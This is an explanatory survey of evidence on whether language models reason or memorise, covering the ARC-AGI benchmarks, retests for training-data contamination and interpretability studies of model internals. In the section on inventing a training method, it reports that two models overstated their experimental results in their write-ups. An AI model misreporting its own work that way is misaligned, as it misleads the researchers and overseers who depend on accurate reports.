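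In the first example of an invented puzzle, a grid with one blue cell is paired with a grid in which a blue line runs from that cell to the right-hand edge. In the second, a single red cell becomes a red line down to the bottom edge. The test grid contains one cell of each colour. A language model might receive it as the rows 100, 020 and 000, where 1 is blue and 2 is red. The answer is 111, 020 and 020, because blue cells extend right and red cells extend down.

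Real puzzles can be much harder. In one, a light blue rectangle hides part of an intricate pattern, and the solver has to supply the missing part. In the comments on Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), one reader reported looking at it for three minutes without success. Another suggested mirroring the opposite side, but the pattern is off-centre, so part of the mirror image would fall outside the grid. A third filled in the lower half by reflecting the pattern from top to bottom, and the rest by rotating another part of it.

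Some puzzles are public, for training and practice. The organisers keep others secret for the official test, which protects against contamination much better than publishing the whole benchmark online would.

### June 2024

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, offering over $1 million for open-source systems that could solve the puzzles. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) posted an update under the words "AGI remains unsolved" and "New ideas still needed". Six months later, ARC Prize wrote that progress towards AGI "had stalled" by June 2024.

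In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), Chollet called a language model a "big interpolative memory" that stores many small programs, or templates for solving problems. In his view, the model answers a new question by fetching a suitable template and filling in the values. He called the grade-school problems of GSM8K a "memorization benchmark" because a finite set of templates covers them. He considered ARC different because "you cannot memorize the solution programs in advance", so a solver has to put together a new program for every puzzle. Scaling, he said, would increase a model's skill and usefulness "but not its intelligence".

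When Patel asked about the next year, Chollet was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80%". He said it could happen, but that one would then have to look at how the model did it, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model was given something truly unlike its training data and could "adapt on the fly".

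The scores at the time supported Chollet. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet said that average people scored about 85%, though that figure came from online workers solving the easier training puzzles. The best contest entry, from a team led by Jack Cole, had scored about 34%. The team trained a small language model on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it a little more on the examples in each test puzzle. Chollet said the model would have scored 1% or 2% without that last step, and he took this as evidence that ordinary models fail because they stop learning once training ends.

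Patel offered another explanation, that models simply have trouble seeing grids. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write out as text, and that a model trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them. Patel also brought up an apparent case of learning on the spot, in which Gemini 1.5 could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers after Google gave it a grammar book and a dictionary.

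### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

That same month, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used GPT-4o to score far above 5%. He showed it each puzzle as images and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and asked for a Python program to carry out the hidden rule. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle. Then he picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each one produced and collected about 3,000 corrected versions. He ran all the programs on the example grids, kept those that got every example right, and submitted the three answers they produced most often.

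The method solved 50% of 100 puzzles from the public test set, with a standard error of five percentage points. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would have taken around two million programs per puzzle. The project took him six days and cost about $40,000.

Some other systems had matched or beaten Greenblatt's method on the same public puzzles, but their scores dropped more on the secret ones. ARC Prize reported that a version of his method with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43% and led the leaderboard for puzzles that weren't public. That result makes it unlikely that GPT-4o had mostly memorised public puzzles from its training data.

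Greenblatt argued that his result rules out at least one of three claims: that solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on the spot, that picking from a few thousand programs doesn't count as learning, and that language models never learn anything while answering. He rejected the third. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because selection works only if a correct program is among the candidates. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 printable characters, and a few thousand random ones would practically never include a program that solves the puzzle, so GPT-4o must have used the examples to get close.

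Some commenters gave Greenblatt most of the credit because he had studied the benchmark and devised the strategy. He answered that people also need schooling and tools, and nobody concludes from this that they don't think for themselves. Other commenters said that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is the kind of hybrid that critics of pure scaling had recommended. One of them said that a high score from a model that simply read the puzzle and returned the answer would show that hybrids aren't needed.

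Greenblatt's experiment also partly supports Patel's point about perception. GPT-4o couldn't reliably read the colours in an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, the score rose from 25% to 30% as Greenblatt improved his prompts and the way he wrote out the grids. Poor perception therefore explains some of the failures, but it can't account for most of them.

### o3 and the price of an answer

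In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported results for an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 non-public puzzles.

| o3-preview setting | Answers sampled per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computation | 6 | 75.7% | $27 |
| More computation | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

A person would have done the work for about $5 per puzzle. Estimates of the model's cost depend on assumptions about what OpenAI would charge. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported $6,677 for 400 public puzzles on the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. By March 2025, *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* (Data Phoenix) put the estimate at around $200 per puzzle. The table uses a later, lower price. Whatever the price, the more expensive setting used about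 172 times as much computation as the cheaper one and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of computation.

Cost matters more here than on most benchmarks because Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. But the cost per puzzle measures computation, not how much experience a system needs to learn a skill, which is what Chollet's definition concerns. A model that solved each puzzle for a cent might still have been trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

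Chollet's forecast was wrong on the wide reading, because an LLM passed 80% after six months. At its cheaper setting, o3 scored 82.8% on the public test puzzles, but it needed the very expensive setting to pass 80% on the puzzles that were not public. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. But the public training set is meant to prepare solvers for the test, and it contains hundreds of puzzles, far fewer than the millions Chollet had warned about.

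Chollet, who wrote the announcement, called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He thought it searched through possible chains of thought, in effect writing programs in ordinary language. If so, o3 met the commenter's condition for showing that a hybrid with executable code isn't needed. Chollet said that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores, and he doesn't regard o3 as simply a language model. His claim holds on the narrow reading, at least for models that answer directly, since GPT-4o scored only 5%.

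### Two new versions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later.

| Version | Task | Early scores | People | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule from example grids | GPT-3: 0% | About 85% on the training puzzles | o3-preview: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with harder rules | 0% to 4% | Could solve every puzzle without training | Contest winner: 91.25% (December 2026) |
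| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play a game without instructions | 0.51% | Could finish every game | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% with its reasoning kept; Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% on the standard set-up (December 2026) |

In December 2024, early tests suggested that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to below 30%. The score was much lower at launch, when Data Phoenix reported an estimated 4% for o3 on its low setting, 1% for o1-pro and 0% for GPT-4.5.

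The best contest entry reached 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the secret puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Contest entries have to run offline, so they can't use the large commercial models. One system with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. GPT-3 was about 2,300 times larger and couldn't solve even the easier first version of the benchmark. The success of a small, specialised system gives some support to the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

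ARC-AGI-3 is a bigger change. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player has to work these out by trying actions and noticing what changes. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. A system gets 100% only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as those people.

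In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Scores then rose very fast, partly because the testers changed how they ran the models.

### What a model may remember

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores to the official test software, which discards a model's reasoning between moves, except for any notes it writes. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

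ARC Prize now reports results both ways. The figures in this table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal.

| Model | Date of result | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Letting a model keep its reasoning between moves seems fair as a test of what it can do, because human players remember their earlier thoughts too. It also gives the model no hints about the games. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, since it treats all their models alike. Either way, GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that it adapted to something new. With its reasoning kept, it scored almost 100% on games that were not public, and ARC Prize found that it took fewer actions than the median person on 96%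 of levels.

Other software adds more human help. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and plan with it. They reported a score of 99% with two Claude models, but the games were public, and they reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. These results measure a model and its software together, as Greenblatt's did.

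### Has the goal moved?

Each time models did well on one version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, ARC Prize released another that they failed. To a critic, this looks just like the pattern Pamela McCorduck described, in which critics responded to each new thing a computer could do by saying it wasn't thinking.

The dates mostly support ARC Prize. Work on ARC-AGI-2 had begun by 2022, when language models could solve hardly any of the original puzzles. The December 2024 announcement also set an end point for the series, saying that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize now describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between people and AI. A series of tests is a reasonable way to do that, and Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence has stayed the same.

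But a new version of ARC doesn't make a failed forecast about an old one correct. In a passage from June 2024 that Greenblatt quotes, Chollet said ARC's resistance to memorisation was "the huge blocker for LLM performance". The later versions were also meant to resist memorisation, but GPT-6 Astra still did very well on ARC-AGI-3. Unfamiliar rules are clearly not an insurmountable obstacle for reasoning models.

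Near-zero scores at launch are also weak evidence that models can't deal with novelty in general, because the designers were looking for tasks that models fail. Marcus and Davis's prompts had the same problem, and they also lacked ARC's check that people can solve the tasks. The time models take to catch up is more informative. o3's result came about five years after the launch of the first version, while GPT-6 Astra's came less than six months after the launch of ARC-AGI-3.

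ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. This could be a change of goal, because the 2024 stopping rule was about tasks that ordinary people find easy, and most people don't find inventing easy. If ordinary people also fail the new tasks, a model's failure won't show that it lacks something they have.

### The right grid from the wrong rule

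A solver can produce the right grid without having found the intended rule. In the invented puzzle, the blue cell might have been on the left edge and the red cell on the top edge. A solver could then conclude that a line always runs away from the edge its cell touches, whatever the cell's colour. If the test grid contained just one blue cell, on the left edge, this rule would earn full marks. But if the blue cell were on the top edge, away from the corners, it would send the line down instead of to the right.

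*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model can apply the rule it has inferred from a puzzle to closely related cases. It uses the original ARC puzzles because models now solve nearly all of them. This test measures what Chollet meant by a skill better than one correct grid does, because a skill should work in more than one case.

Lucky guesses are a smaller concern. Greenblatt noted that some puzzles leave only a choice between two colours, which is easy to get right with three guesses. But when he allowed two guesses instead of three, his score fell only slightly, from 50% to 48%.

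Wrong rules are easier to detect in ARC-AGI-3's games because a player has to complete several levels, and a rule that happens to work on one may fail on the next. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to track the game and plan its moves. This is hard to explain if the model only fetches stored templates, although it may have built the rules from familiar parts. Chollet accepts that people also build from familiar parts, and said in 2024 that reasoning needs memory to supply its building blocks.

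### Inventing a training method

ARC's rules are new to the solver, but somebody already knows them, and most people can work them out. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of a more demanding kind of novelty. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method of training AI systems as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

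The comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Most research ideas fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched that one either. Still, 15% and 2% are low, and they came in the same month that OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. One possible reason is that a model can check a step in a proof quickly and exactly, while a training experiment is slow and its results are noisy.

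Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method. Their training data already described that method, so their results are weak evidence about their ability to invent. A test like this needs a new discovery for each generation of models, whereas ARC's designers can write more puzzles.

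## Retests on new and altered problems

When a model does well on a published benchmark, a skeptic can say that it remembers the answers. Researchers have tested that explanation by giving models problems they can't have seen, or familiar problems with something changed.

### How a test gets into the training data

Sites such as GitHub host copies of benchmarks and their official solutions, and test questions also appear in forum discussions, translations and exercises that imitate them. Many developers delete any training document that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this doesn't catch paraphrases. A benchmark can also influence a model without leaking, if the developer trains several versions and releases the one that scores best on it.

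Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. A contaminated model may be able to finish a test question from its opening words, or may assign the question's text an unusually high probability. But the model might have solved the question without having been trained on it, so these signs don't show how much contamination raised its score.

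A retest measures that more directly. Each column of the table shows the result we would expect from a model that has learned only what is named in the column's heading.

| Retest | Answers to particular problems | Steps for particular problems | Usual method for a type of problem | General method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Write new problems of the same type | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
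| Change the rules of the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

All three retests depend on the new version being as hard as the old one. If it is harder, scores will fall even if the model has memorised nothing.

### A thousand new word problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade school math word problems. People wrote the new problems without using language models.

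The new problems were written to be as hard as those in GSM8K, and were matched to them in number of steps and size of answers. Nineteen people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and another model, both trained on text that predated GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

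The worst-affected models scored eight percentage points lower on the new problems. On tests of this size, that drop is about five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Memorised answers can't account for those solutions, though familiarity with this type of problem could.

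Leaked questions probably caused only part of the drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to lose more points, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the test problems, yet their scores barely fell.

The leading models may have avoided a drop in scores because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had filtered the data for that model alone.

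### Changed numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with adjustable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on these 5,000 variants, on harder versions with extra clauses, and on versions with an irrelevant detail added. These are some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | 100 originals | Changed names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant detail |
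|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. But changing the numbers in the problems, which tests for memorised answers, made little difference to the best models' scores.

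The extra clauses lowered the smaller models' scores much more, but they also make a problem harder. In one template, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $6 + $25 = $31. The harder version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. The same call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. A weaker student who hadn't memorised the easier version would also make more mistakes on the harder one.

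### When five points are noise

Suppose a model scores 95% on an old test and 90% on a new one. If each test has 100 problems, the standard error of the difference is √(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100), or about 3.7 percentage points. The five-point drop is 1.35 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. With 5,000 separate problems in each test, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so the same drop is more than nine standard errors and chance would practically never produce it.

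*GSM-Symbolic* compared results on 5,000 variants with results on only 100 original problems, which limits the precision of the comparison. A model that gets 90% of such problems right in the long run will get at least 95 out of 100 right about 6% of the time. The variants also aren't independent, because a model that makes an error on one template may repeat it in all 50 versions.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than the middle of their range of scores on the variants. That looks too consistent to be luck, but every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would appear to get worse.

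Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. But if a model had a fixed 79% chance of solving every problem, its scores would typically vary by about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 problems. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that several of Mirzadeh and colleagues' findings were not statistically significant. In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, a true reasoner has no fixed chance of success. It either can solve a problem and every renamed version of it, or it can't. The models fell short of this reasonable ideal, but a lack of perfect consistency is a much weaker charge than an inability to reason.

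Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for the shared templates. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in about half of these cases. But with only 100 originals, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may also do slightly worse on the variants.

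Arithmetic slips probably explain some of the drop, but not all. Mirzadeh found that Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. On a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, or about two points, while the model's score fell by eight points.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more, even for reasoning models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the distracting detail generally did not help.

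Leaked answers are unlikely to explain such mistakes, since a model that had memorised the original solution would have ignored the kiwis' size. Mirzadeh and colleagues think models turn statements into operations without understanding them. Another explanation is that models treat every number in a school problem as relevant, because it usually is.

Some of the details meant to be irrelevant could also be read as relevant. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why it is included.

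In March 2026 other researchers repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so the researchers had Opus write 945 new distracting details. On the full set, scores fell about as much as in the original experiment. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 select the problems whose added detail no sensible reader would use, such as a bulk discount on 50 or more items when the customer buys fewer. This left only 117 problems. On those, the models lost between zero and two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

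GPT-4o lost about 32 points in the 2024 experiment, and almost none of that drop remained here, so the change reflects the questions more than progress in the models. The result is not conclusive, though. With 117 problems, the test could miss a real drop of three or four points. GPT-5.5, as the judge, may also have kept only the details that are easy for any language model to ignore. A second model used as a judge kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, but human judges would be a better check.

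### Adding in base nine

Changing a problem's numbers or story leaves the method of solution unchanged. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, instead changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks by altering one assumption in each, such as the base in which numbers are written. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, one first adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. One then writes 3 and carries 1, so the answer is 63 instead of the 62 it would be in base 10. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but memorized base-10 answers don't help.

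The table gives GPT-4's scores, in percent, when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predict the output of a Python program | Lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Draw logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

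The chess score is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Wu and colleagues used easier questions to check whether GPT-4 had understood the new rule, and it usually had. It named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases and always gave the correct positions of the knights and bishops.

GPT-4's performance depended more on how common a rule was than on how close it was to the usual one. It did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This would be expected if it relied partly on sums it had seen.

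However, GPT-4 improved quickly with examples. A single worked example raised its score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised its score in base 9 to 88.4%. Sixteen examples cover very few of the possible sums, so GPT-4 must have had a more general method that it often failed to use without examples. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. They had no human scores to compare with, and most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9 at first.

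This experiment used models from early 2023. The closest comparison for current models is the planning test with every name replaced by a random string, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse. That test changes the names but keeps the rules, so it is a milder change than a new number base. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a more severe change, and the best models now complete them.

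### Likely and unlikely answers

A model may also do worse on a problem simply because the right answer is an unusual piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that a system trained mostly to predict likely text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, and should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones.

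"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do worse when a task or its answer is rare in text. One of its 11 tasks was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The size of the shift also made a difference. A shift of 13 places is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

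GPT-4 showed the same pattern in arithmetic. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the calculation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

These results are stronger evidence than a collection of odd mistakes, because McCoy and colleagues worked out beforehand which problems should be harder. They predicted that models would do worse on unlikely cases than on likely ones, not that models would always fail at such tasks, so a later model could score much higher and still fit the prediction.

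The following year, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher depended on how likely the sentence was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed. o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But the gap returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The model also wrote a longer chain of thought for some of the rare tasks, even when it got them right.

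The 47% is impressive because nobody can guess an improbable string of words from its general style, so o1-preview must have decoded those messages. The likely sentences may have been easier because a model that decodes most of the letters can guess the rest, as a person can when reading bad handwriting. The difference in accuracy therefore shows that next-word training still influenced o1-preview's answers, but it is poor evidence that the model had no method.

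### Half a question is enough

Two studies from 2025 led to opposite conclusions about how far to trust a score. One concerned reports from several groups that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. This was puzzling because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University suspected contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model reproduced the missing part word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In a test with shorter excerpts, one problem was cut to "For how many positive integers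 n > 1 is". A general Qwen2.5 model supplied the rest, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered seven, the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1. The opening words don't contain enough information to work out that answer.

On a newer benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and got 2% of the answers right. The team then generated random arithmetic problems and repeated the reinforcement learning on those. Random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse. Correct rewards still took the model beyond what it could do before.

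The word-for-word completions are very clear evidence of contamination. The training experiment is harder to interpret, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. Some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the prompt format. The study gives good reason to distrust Qwen2.5's scores on old tests, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning only retrieves memorised answers.

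### New olympiad problems

In the other study, *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading reasoning models the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the competition and graded their full proofs. Nearly all scored under 5%. Reasoning models were already doing very well on the AIME, so the low scores could be read as a sign that those results came from memory.

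But the AIME requires only final answers. The low scores on proofs showed that the models could not yet write rigorous ones, and did not show whether they had memorised anything.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad only four months later. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, is capable of winning gold on the same problems, according to the title of another 2025 paper cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). The problems were new on both occasions, so contamination can't explain the difference between the results.

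## Measurements inside the models

A model that solves a new problem can't have remembered the answer, but the solution alone doesn't show how the model found it. Claims about whether models understand concern that process, so researchers who want to test those claims have to examine the model's internal computation.

### Reading and editing a network

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns one list of numbers into another. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, called activations, but they come without labels. To find out what information they contain, researchers use a method called probing. They record the activations for thousands of texts about which they already know some fact, then train a small separate program, the probe, to work out that fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information.

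Even if a probe can read a fact from a model's activations, the model may not use that fact. A powerful probe may also calculate the fact from a copy of the input in the activations, instead of reading it. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps to rule this out. Intervention is the stronger test. Researchers change the activations to represent a different fact, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

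### An Othello board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on a small GPT-style network that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. The network received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square. The lists did not describe the board, identify neighbouring squares or mention that discs change colour.

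Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then trained another copy without the games that open on square C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

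The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe can only add up the activations with fixed weights, while a nonlinear one can combine them in more complicated ways. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe got wrong at the layer where it did best. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
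| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. The same kind of probe did far worse on the untrained network, so the probe was not computing the board by itself. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one white disc as black. The network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board, so the network was using this information to predict moves.

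The linear probe did badly because it was trained to read each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records whether a disc is "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent's). The player to move alternates between black and white, so no fixed weighting can recover the colour, but a linear probe can read "mine", "yours" and "empty" well. Researchers could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

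*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery of a board representation inside the network to hearing legal moves called out while you play Othello, then finding two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your board. The network is in much the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus, and Li and colleagues cite Bender and Koller's paper as an example of the view they were testing. In Othello, the symbols alone carried enough information to reconstruct the situation behind them. But ordinary writing leaves out a great deal about the situation it describes, unlike a complete list of Othello moves.

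### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Real language models are harder to examine because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others as the model produced its answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated each tracing as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or activating features in the real model.

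When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using Texas as an intermediate step, not only recalling a memorised association, although a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active.

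The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at that point changed the middle of the line as well as the end. In 25 other poems, activating the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. A model trained to predict one word at a time can evidently prepare for a later word, though the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

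### Two ways to add

Tests of multiplication did not show whether models combine memorised sums by anything like the school method. For 36 + 59, at least, Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combined two results. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the memorised fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five was enough to identify the answer as 95.

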